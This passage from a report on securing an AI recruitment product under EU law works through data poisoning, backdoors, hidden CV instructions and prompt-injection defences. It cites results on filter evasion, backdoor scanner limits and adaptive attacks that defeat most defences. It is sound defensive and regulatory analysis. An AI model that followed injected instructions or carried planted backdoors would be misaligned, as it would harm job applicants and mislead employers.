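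| Delivery | Will the employer run what the testers tested? | The employer's copy and settings | Tampering in transit, abuse of unsafe settings | Signature checks, safe defaults, clear instructions | Ship, restrict or hold back |

### Why the order matters

Poisoned records are easiest to deal with before training, when someone can delete them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". By then the data has affected the model's weights. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) compares the remaining repairs. Filters around the model take hours to add but treat only the symptoms. More fine-tuning takes days and reduces the risk without removing it, while full retraining takes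 weeks to months and could work. The recruitment company might redo its own fine-tuning faster than that, but if the pre-trained model was poisoned, it would have to wait for the supplier.

A rough calculation shows when an early check pays for itself. Let C be the cost of the check, p the chance that the data contains poison, q the chance that the check would find it, and R the cost of repairing the product after release. The check is worth its cost if

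$$p \times q \times R > C$$

Suppose the check costs €5,000 and finds poison half the time, and a repair would cost €300,000. The check saves money on average if p is above about 3.3%, but few attacks are on record, so nobody has a reliable value for p. The formula also includes only the manufacturer's costs and assumes that someone would eventually discover the poison. If nobody did, the manufacturer would pay nothing and all the harm would fall on the wrongly ranked applicants, so a check can be justified even when p is below the threshold.

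Adversarial attacks are different because nobody can measure how well they work until there is a finished model to attack. An input that fools an early version may fail after fine-tuning, and one that fails at first may later work. The rest of the product can also affect whether an attack succeeds, as the tests of road-sign stickers on real cars suggest. Tests during development can help a manufacturer choose between models, but it has to repeat them on the release version, with the product's real instructions, documents and permissions.

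Prevention has to start before the final tests. If those tests show that a hidden instruction can make the model send emails, the manufacturer may have to rebuild part of the product to remove that ability.

### Planning: whether to use a model

ETSI requires developers to document the problem they want to solve and the security risks when deciding whether to create an AI system. Some tasks should be done without one. For example, if a job requires a driving licence, a yes-or-no question on the application form can sort the applicants. Applicants can lie on the form, but they cannot change the result by rewording a CV, and the recruiter can ask to see the licence.

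The manufacturer also has to consider uses it did not intend. Its brochure may say that recruiters should read every application, but an employer with four hundred of them will probably read only the top twenty. An attack that moves an applicant from 15th place to 30th would then rule that person out, although it would hardly matter if recruiters read everything. The manufacturer should therefore base the assessment on how employers are likely to use the product. It should also consider what would happen if an employer used the scores to choose staff for redundancy, and whether it would support or block that use.

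During planning, the manufacturer should also ask how long the supplier will maintain the pre-trained model. The European Union lets manufacturers consider the support periods of core third-party components when setting their own. Even so, a manufacturer that must support its software for five years has a problem if the supplier stops fixing the model after two.

### Design: sources, permissions and fallbacks

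The designer decides which data the model will learn from and which documents it will look up. One choice is whether the model will learn from recruiters' corrections. If it doesn't, a dishonest recruiter cannot use corrections to change other employers' rankings, though the model may improve more slowly.

Permissions need the same scrutiny. ETSI's standard allows an AI system only the access to other systems that its function requires, and the developer must assess the risk of that access. The recruitment model needs to read the list of recognised diplomas but not edit it. It may not need to process images either, and ETSI tells developers to manage the risk from abilities the product doesn't use. If the product passes only text to the model, an applicant cannot hide an instruction in a picture. These limits reduce the damage from an attack even when the product fails to detect it.

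A fallback is what the software does when its model is unavailable or no longer trustworthy. Here it could list the applications by date of arrival, without scores. The fallback has to be part of the design because without one, an employer would have to keep using the poisoned model or stop recruiting after someone finds a backdoor. It also helps to keep an earlier version of the model that the manufacturer trusts.

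### Development: data and training records

The manufacturer can check its own fine-tuning records more closely than any supplier's data. For each batch, it should know who provided the applications, who made the decisions and who has changed the records since. If a single account reversed two hundred decisions in one night, that would be a good reason to stop, however accurate the model is.

For public data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose researchers report that an attacker controlled a website from 1 to 5 March. A developer that copied the site in February is safe from that attack, but without a recorded date it cannot tell and may have to treat the data as suspect.

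Once the data is ready, the manufacturer should freeze it and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The manufacturer can later use the hash to confirm which version went into training, but not that the data was good, since it may have been poisoned before it was hashed.

Someone can also alter the data or the weights without authorisation during training. ETSI requires separate environments for development and model tuning, with each person's access limited to what they need for their work. It also recommends logging changes to the model's configuration and system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives with every request. Saving a hash of the weights after each training run would let the manufacturer narrow down when an unauthorised change happened.

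### What a supplier can prove

The pre-trained model is harder for the manufacturer to check because usually only the supplier has seen the training data. Each kind of evidence from a supplier leaves something unproven.

| What the manufacturer wants to know | What the supplier can offer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | A digital signature | How the supplier trained it |
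| Which web pages did the model learn from, and when? | A log of addresses and collection times | Whether the log is complete |
| Did the supplier really use the dataset it describes? | A cryptographic link between the dataset's record and the model | Whether the record was true when the supplier made the link |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Test results that the manufacturer can repeat | Triggers that nobody tried |

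The cryptographic link comes from *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), which notes that an analysis of software dependencies can miss a poisoned dataset. The link would reveal whether someone had replaced the record later, but a dishonest supplier could attach a false record from the start. An outside auditor who watched the training would give stronger evidence. For a small model, the auditor could also train a second copy on the listed data and compare the two, but this would be far too expensive for most large language models.

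Model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models), datasheets and software inventories rarely contain verifiable evidence of a model's security, according to *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how code-generating models disclose their sources. The manufacturer therefore has to do some testing itself. ETSI requires developers to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, instead of relying on the published scores.

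Sometimes no supplier offers good evidence. ETSI allows an organisation to use a poorly documented model if it assesses the risk, adds safeguards and can justify the choice, for example because nobody else supplies that component. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a lack of other suppliers is probably not enough justification, because the manufacturer must still make sure that a third-party component does not compromise the product.

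### What an inventory records

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an inventory for an AI system should contain. The list adds to the ordinary software bill of materials.

| Part of the inventory | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Model | Producer, version, hash, training methods, known weaknesses, the earlier model it came from |
| Dataset | Origin, collection method, cleaning and labelling steps, hash, sensitivity |
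| Whole system | Components, data flows, outside services |
| Security | Protections in place, such as prompt-injection controls, and links to known vulnerabilities |

The most useful inventory entry for the recruitment software may be the model its supplier started from. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model and researchers later find a backdoor in the public model, the manufacturer can search its inventory and see that its product may be affected. Without that entry, the manufacturer could miss the connection if it knows the model only by the supplier's brand name.

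The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered having the inventory record how much a system can decide on its own, which would help judge the damage from an attack on an AI agent. It left this out, partly because countries may cover it in other rules. The group says an inventory is not sufficient by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on software inventories until July 2025, liked much of the list but called many of its parts "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

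*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 inventories generated from models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They had a valid structure but were only moderately complete, and often lacked the intended use, the technical limitations or a safety-risk assessment. The study checked only whether entries were present, not whether they were correct. An inventory that Garberding generated for Meta's model Llama 3.1 listed two datasets called "for" and "an", and gave "of Liability" as a technical limitation. The tool had probably picked stray words out of the model's documentation. A program that only checks whether entries are filled in would accept this file, so someone at the manufacturer has to read the entries for the most important components.

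The European Commission has the power to specify the format and elements of the software bill of materials that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. Unless the Commission uses that power to cover datasets, a manufacturer that wants the G7 entries has to ask for them in its contracts.

### What Article 25 obliges suppliers to share

Article 25 of the AI Act gives the manufacturer some leverage over suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union amended the article in July 2026 to list AI models among the things a third party may supply.

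The article does not list training data, logs or test results, but the manufacturer can still argue that it needs them. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, and the manufacturer can hardly choose suitable measures without knowing how the supplier collected the data. The supplier could reply that a summary is enough and that the details are trade secrets. The contract should name the required documents and tests, because the parties could later dispute what counts as "necessary information".

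Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence do not have to make such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an openly published language model must therefore apparently make one. It is hard to see how this would work, since thousands of companies may download the model without contacting the developer.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The recruitment company's supplier may have fine-tuned another firm's model on data from a third firm. The manufacturer may have no contract with those firms, so it should ask its supplier to obtain matching promises from them.

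The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a company becomes the provider of an AI system if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm might take a general tool for scoring documents and sell it for recruitment. Since the amendment, the original provider's duties expressly include sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It doesn't have to share any of this if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the recruitment firm should read the terms of use before it builds anything.

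The European Union also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. But Article 25 applies to recruitment software only from 2 December 2027. A company planning to launch that month will choose its model well before the article applies, and until then the company can get only what it negotiates.

### Production: the model that ships

For software, production mainly means building the package that customers will install. The manufacturer should run its final attack tests on that package. For example, a manufacturer might test the full-size model and then compress its weights so that the software runs on an ordinary office server. Compression changes the weights, so the shipped model may respond differently to the same attack, and the earlier results are no longer reliable.

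After testing, the manufacturer has to make sure that nobody replaces the model. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release. A hash is little help if it is stored on the same server as the model, because an intruder could replace both. A digital signature is harder to fake, since making one requires a secret key that the manufacturer can keep elsewhere. *Cyber Resilience Act Risk Management* (Arzt, Gkoktsis and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing both the files produced by the build and the final release. It also recommends isolating the build computers and restricting access to them, because an intruder there could alter the model before anyone signs it.

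The person who approves the signature should have the test results, the supplier's evidence, and the hashes of the tested and packaged models to compare. If the hashes differ, the approver should send the package back, even if the cause looks harmless.

### Delivery: settings and instructions

The installer should check the model file's signature before loading it and reject the file if the check fails. This protects the product during delivery, but the employer then adds its own hiring criteria, documents and user accounts. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, so the manufacturer cannot run full attack tests on every one. It can test the default and the riskiest combination it allows, and remove options it cannot secure.

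The European Union requires the instructions to allow for secure installation and use. For AI components, they should also cover any remaining weaknesses. ETSI requires developers to tell the organisation running the system about threats they could not resolve, and recommends describing the possible effects and what to do about them. For example, the employer might learn that hidden text can still raise a score in some cases and that recruiters should regularly read a random sample of low-ranked applications. The employer also needs to know who should be able to edit the hiring criteria.

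Instructions are a weak safeguard when safety depends entirely on people following them. If an unsafe setting has no good use, the manufacturer should remove it instead of warning users against it.

### How ETSI and the UK divide the stages

Wired-Gov, which republishes UK government news, reports that the European standard builds on the UK's voluntary code of practice and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI first turned this material into a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European standard followed in December 2025, also with 13 principles, and the UK government planned to update its code to match.

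| Cyber Resilience Act | EN 304 223 | A requirement or recommendation in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Secure design | Document the need for an AI system and its risks |
| Design | Secure design | Limit permissions |
| Development | Secure development | Record where public training data came from |
| Production | Secure development | Publish hashes and test before release |
| Delivery | Secure deployment | Explain limitations and likely failures to users |
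| Maintenance | Secure maintenance | Monitor behaviour and supply updates |
| No separate phase | Secure end of life | Delete models and data safely |

The standard has no separate production phase, so a manufacturer that follows only its headings could easily overlook what happens between testing a model and shipping it. But it is much more specific about training data than the Cyber Resilience Act. It also divides the work among developers, the organisations that run AI systems and those that control the data, and calls for the employer to test the software before using it. A manufacturer cannot rely on that test, because the standard does not bind the employer.

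Two parts of the standard fit EU law poorly. ETSI tells developers to review their systems according to their "risk appetite", but under the Commission's guidance, a company cannot use its own risk tolerance to decide what is secure enough. The standard also defines "end-users" as people who use the system and "affected entities" as those its decisions do not directly affect. Job applicants fit neither definition. The definition of "affected entities" is probably a drafting mistake, but a manufacturer that copied both definitions into its assessment could leave out the people most affected by the system's decisions.

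Its references include the AI Act but not the Cyber Resilience Act. It is a useful checklist, but following it does not establish compliance with either law.

### Do fixed stages suit continuous development?

Many companies no longer develop software one phase at a time. They may reword a model's instructions every day and retrain it every month, and a supplier may update a model it hosts at any time. An assessment organised by phase could be out of date before it has final approval.

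This is a good reason to repeat checks but a weaker reason to abandon the phases, because a manufacturer can repeat only the checks that a change affects.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Attack tests, signature |
| Another year of applications for fine-tuning | Origin of the records, training logs, attack tests, signature |
| Permission to send emails | Design, attack tests, instructions |
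| A different pre-trained model | Supplier evidence and everything after it |
| Use for promotions as well as hiring | Everything from planning onwards |

ETSI similarly requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It also recommends that they treat a major update as a new model and run new security tests.

Software can do part of this assessment. Arzt and colleagues describe automated gates that stop a release if, for example, a scan finds a critical vulnerability. A gate for AI components could reject a model with an unknown hash, a dataset with no recorded source, or a build that fails too many attack tests. These gates are fast and consistent, but they catch only the problems they are set up to check for, so they can miss a backdoor whose trigger is not already known.

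Small updates also add up. If an attacker slips 30 false records into each monthly batch and every batch looks too minor for a full review, the training data will contain 270 after nine months. This is roughly the number used to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The manufacturer should therefore regularly check the whole accumulated dataset as well as the newest batch, and set a date for a full review however small the changes have been.

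The objection is strongest for a model that keeps learning while people use it, because testers never have a finished version to attack. The manufacturer can avoid this by collecting feedback continuously but training on it in batches, then freezing and testing each new version before release. If the manufacturer lets the model learn in real time instead, the tests before release apply only to the version first released.

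## Which defences work, and what can tests show?

Testing each version before release reduces the risk only if the product has defences that work. An assessor has to judge a defence by the residual risk, which also depends on the attacker. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents from a language model's training data. If an attacker planted 500, only 50 remain, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues even 100 were too few to create a simple backdoor. But if the attacker planted 3,000, 300 remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough in those experiments.

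### Keeping poison out of the training data

Provenance checks, which use the records of origin, hashes and signatures described in the previous section, need few resources and don't reduce the model's accuracy. But they miss poisoned data from a trusted source, such as a dishonest recruiter with a valid account, so the manufacturer also has to examine the data itself.

Most filters look for records that stand out. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes filters that group records by how a model represents them and discard those whose content does not match their label. These filters often miss clean-label attacks and other poison that looks statistically normal. Another method discards the records that are hardest for a model to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 records, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the hardest half removed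 only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the records at random. The poison trained the model to refuse certain requests. Refusing was easier to learn than answering, so the poisoned records did not look difficult.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested the same two kinds of filter on crude and subtle poison. One looked for unusual word counts, and the other had a language model judge each record. Both caught every record that contained an odd trigger word, though the judge also discarded 6% of the clean ones. The subtle poison consisted of short, ordinary answers written by a model that had been told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, with every open reference to the target removed. Neither filter caught more than 6% of these records, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. GPT-4.1 trained on data filtered by the best-informed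 judge still named the UK as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when a tenth of the records had been removed at random.

In the main experiments, however, all the training records were poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of records. The attack therefore endangers manufacturers that buy a whole fine-tuning dataset, or have another company's model write one, more than those that collect records from many employers.

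Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the data and the trained model. Their own audits worked only partly. When they asked poisoned models direct questions, a judge found something odd in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The audits did much worse when a poisoned model showed its planted preference only after a trigger.

### Letting many models vote

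Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from poison that gets past the filters. They divide the training records into separate shares, train one model on each share and let the models vote. A fixed rule based on a record's own content decides which share it goes into, so an inserted record can affect only one model. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of inserted or deleted records that cannot change the result is

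$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. (The full formula subtracts one more vote from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up.) Suppose 51 models judge an applicant, and 36 recommend an interview while 15 recommend rejection. The lead is 21 votes, so ρ is 10. Ten false records could switch ten votes at most, which would leave the result at 26 to 25. An eleventh could reverse it.

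This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes in the records, but the manufacturer has to train 51 models, and if it has 5,100 old applications, each model learns from only 100. The protection also varies widely with the task. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test results against more than 500 inserted images, but against only nine for a harder set of small colour photographs.

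In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) still describe this kind of voting as the leading defence with a guarantee against general poisoning, but they found that fewer models can be enough. The original formula assumes that one bad record can always switch a model's vote. By instead calculating how many false labels each model could withstand, they guaranteed the typical correct answer on the colour photographs against 219 false labels with ten models. With 1,000 models the figure was 173. Their method covers only changed labels and is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, so it is an approximation for real ones.

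For the recruitment software, voting would protect only against poison in the fine-tuning records. If all 51 models started from the same pre-trained model, a backdoor in that model could switch every vote at once. Training 51 large language models from scratch would be far too expensive for almost any manufacturer.

### Searching a model for backdoors

A manufacturer that buys a model can scan it for hidden triggers. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner has the model write text freely, because it may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, and then looks for recurring phrases that change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The lack of false alarms is only weak evidence that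 they are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

If one in 100 models on the market had a backdoor like those in the test, a clean scan would lower the chance that a particular model had one from 1% to about 0.12%. For a different kind of backdoor, the chance might hardly change. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

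Other detectors start from a harmful output and search for the trigger that causes it. One in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) searches for a phrase that makes the model give the same suspicious output whatever else the prompt contains. The more harmless prompts the phrase works on, the more reason there is to suspect the model. This method is better suited to backdoors that produce a fixed output than to a backdoor that slightly lowers the scores of certain applicants.

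### Adversarial training and input checks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks a model while training it and teaches it the right response to each attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter called this the most successful defence among those supported by experiments rather than proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They also pointed out that when such a model withstands an attack, this shows only that the particular attack found no weakness.

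OpenAI has applied the idea to language models on a large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained one model to find prompt injections and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, an amount available to only a few companies. In an exercise kept out of the training, the attacker's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, but this may overstate the model's robustness because it had learned to resist the same attacker's methods. In tests using other attacks and tasks kept out of the training, the model resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

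Input checks are meant to stop an attack before the model reads it. The recruitment software could compare the text in a CV file with the text visible on the page and set aside any CV where they differ. This would catch white-on-white instructions but not instructions in plain view. For images, the survey of AI security describes a check that measures how much a model's answer varies when the input is changed. An answer that never changes can be a sign of a backdoor trigger.

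Trained detectors can also do well on one set of attacks and badly on another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another set. After a trivial change to the attacks, it missed all of them.

### Randomised smoothing

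Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for a classifier f. The software makes many copies of an input x, adds random noise ε to each, and returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise. If an attacker changes x slightly, the noisy copies of the new input will mostly resemble those of the old one, so a class with a large majority keeps it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than the radius R:

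$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The top class receives a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the normal distribution, or bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and a 90% vote for the top class, the runner-up has at most 10%, so

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,\big(1.28 - (-1.28)\big) = 0.64$$

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of up to 64% of the scale to one pixel, or about 2% to each of 1,000 pixels. It does not cover most stickers. A sticker that changed 2,500 pixels by half the scale each would produce a change of size 25, about 39 times the radius.

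The guarantee has other limits:

- It applies to the smoothed answer, so a product that runs the original classifier just once gets no protection.
- The software can only estimate the vote. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies favour one class, the true share is above about 87% with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 0.56.
- The answer is stable but may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats it as an attacker's goal to find an altered input whose wrong answer has a certified radius of its own.

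Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this in 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Newer methods may do better.

| Radius | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A camera that reads road signs also has little time to classify a thousand noisy copies of each frame. The method suits CVs poorly because it is unclear what adding a little of this noise to a word would mean, and because an applicant can rewrite the whole document.

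### Protecting a product when its model fails

A language model reads instructions and data as a single text, so training cannot guarantee that it will ignore an instruction in a document. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, not by recognising malicious text better. The equivalent for an AI agent is to have ordinary code outside the model decide which actions to allow.

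The simplest version is the permission limits from the design stage, which hold even when the model follows a hidden instruction. A more flexible version tracks where information came from, treating the employer's request as trusted and a CV as untrusted. Once the model has read untrusted text, code outside the model blocks it from authorising any sensitive action, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

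CaMeL and Progent are two research systems of this kind. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and who may receive it, and checks the labels before every action. Progent checks each action against a list of rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler safeguard: ordinary code that searches the model's answers for secrets before the user sees them. Every defence in the study that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

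| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the type it is meant to stop | Completed 77% of tasks, against 84% without it, and processed about 2.8 times as much text |
| Progent, original test | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Needs a suitable set of rules |
| Progent, independent test | 4.2%, down from 25.8% | Tested on one small model |
| Code that checks answers for secrets | None of 15,000 | Works only if code can recognise the harmful output |

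These defences depend on correctly labelling which text is trusted. If an employee copies text from a stranger's email into a request, the system treats it as a trusted instruction. The CaMeL paper also shows that information can leak indirectly, through what the system does rather than the data it sends.

The recruitment software is harder to protect because the model is permitted to score applicants, so a hidden instruction that raises an applicant's score breaks no rule. The manufacturer can at least have the model read each application separately, so that one CV cannot affect another applicant's score. It could also limit the model to copying facts, such as diplomas and years of experience, into fixed fields, and let ordinary code calculate the score. A hidden instruction might still falsify a field, but a recruiter could check that field against the CV. This design would probably lose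 some of the judgement that made a language model attractive.

### Attackers who know the defence

A manufacturer has to choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it. A fair test gives the testers the same advantage. In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and adjust their attacks as they see how it responds.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences for language models using adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences marked or repeated trusted text so that the model would give it more weight. They let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. All eight defences tested in *Adaptive Attacks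 Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) also failed. Even without adaptive attackers, results from a single benchmark can mislead, because *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

In these tests, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A manufacturer might therefore object that the tests are too harsh. A defence that takes a week to defeat might deter an ordinary job applicant, but probably not someone who buys a copy of the software to practise on.

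*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test result depends on the attacker. In 100 scenarios, teams of AI agents tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, it resisted in only 87% of scenarios, and in 66% after up to 320 attempts.

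The openly available models did far worse. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted the strongest attacker in only one of 100 scenarios. The unwanted actions were mostly harmless, and models might refuse harmful ones more often. The researchers also turned off Google's protections outside the Gemini models, so a complete product could do better. Even so, a manufacturer that builds on an open model should assume that a determined attacker can get it to follow their instructions.

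Systems that control actions from outside the model have had less of this testing. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the ordinary attacks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they used a single handwritten attack on a small model. Fixed rules should be harder to get around than a detector, because clever wording does not change what the rules allow.

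### What a test result proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves much less, because the next attacker may be more skilled, have more time or try something else. A manufacturer can partly measure how good its testers are by planting a backdoor in a copy of the product and checking whether they find it. If they don't, their failure to find a backdoor in the real product is weak evidence that it has none.

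Random tests can put an upper bound on a product's failure rate, but only for cases like those tested. If a product fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n random tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. A manufacturer that tests 300 randomly chosen genuine job applications without an error can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate for such applications is below 1%. It has learned almost nothing about the error rate for CVs written to fool the model, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

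A certificate, such as the smoothing radius or the voting guarantee, covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. But an attacker can choose a method outside those assumptions, such as a larger sticker or a poisoned pre-trained model. An assessor should therefore compare the assumptions with the threat model before relying on a certificate.

### Measures and tests in prEN 18282

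Clause 10 of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, groups measures by type of threat. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. "Control" means limiting the consequences, for example by restricting permissions. Threats to generative AI have their own section.

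Clause 11 covers testing. The examples in this table are illustrations for the recruitment software, not requirements from the draft.

| Kind of testing in clause 11 | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Add false records to a copy of the fine-tuning data, retrain and see how far the rankings move |
| Adversarial | Have testers rewrite weak CVs and see how high they can score |
| Confidentiality | Try to work out whether a certain person's application was in the fine-tuning data |
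| Model or algorithm exploitation | Check whether very long CVs get higher scores regardless of their content |
| Composite and red-team | Let testers combine methods, as a real attacker would |

For adversarial testing, the draft has further headings on choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. This assumption matters most for interpreting a result, because a defence that works well against an attacker who knows little can fail against one who knows more. Clause 11 also covers the events during a product's life that call for testing and the acceptance criteria that determine whether a product passes.

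The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is good enough. It states that its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative, but must justify this in the technical documentation. The text may still change. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July, and publication is planned for January 2027.

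A useful acceptance criterion would specify the attacker, the effort allowed, the highest acceptable success rate and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. For example, the manufacturer might give five testers full knowledge of the defences and a week to work. The product would pass if they got an unqualified applicant into the top 20 for no more than two of 100 vacancies, and if the defences lowered accuracy on honest applications by no more than one percentage point. The manufacturer should measure that loss for different groups of applicants as well as overall, because an average can hide a larger loss for some groups. It should also set the limits before testing begins, since a team that has already measured a 5% failure rate may be tempted to decide that 5% is acceptable.

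## What must happen when an attack is found after release?

A product that passed every test before release can still face an attack that nobody had thought of. The recruitment software runs on employers' own servers, so its manufacturer doesn't see the applications or the scores. The manufacturer has to rely on employers to report odd results, or on the software to send back summaries, such as the weekly spread of scores.

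### What monitoring can notice

Drift is a gradual change in a component's inputs or outputs, such as a fall in average scores over several months. Someone may be poisoning the feedback the model learns from, or the mix of applicants may simply have changed.

An odd error pattern is a more specific sign of an attack. Suppose graduates of one college normally make the shortlist 20% of the time, but one month only two of 50 do. Chance alone would produce a result that low about 0.13% of the time. However, a manufacturer that watched 1,000 groups of this size would expect about one false alarm a month.

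Unusual queries, such as hundreds of nearly identical CVs, can reveal that someone is searching for wording that works, but an attacker who practises on a private copy of the software leaves no such trace.

A dormant backdoor gives no sign, and even an active one is hard to spot. If three of 200,000 applications contain the trigger and reviewers check a random 1%, they have about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of them, and they would still have to recognise that its score was wrong.

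The manufacturer may therefore first hear of a backdoor from outsiders. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) mention customers, security researchers and government agencies as possible sources, but explain that the reporting duty does not oblige a manufacturer to monitor these channels. By itself, this would favour companies that avoid looking. The Act reduces this problem by also requiring manufacturers to provide a contact point for vulnerability reports and to test their products regularly. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough.

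Article 72 of the AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider also needs a monitoring plan. The Commission must issue guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

### What to report, and by when

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability counts as *actively exploited* once reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it against a system whose owner did not allow this. An incident is *severe* if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code.

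ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that manufacturers report through a single online platform. The report goes to ENISA and a national cybersecurity response team, which normally passes it to teams in other countries where the product is available.

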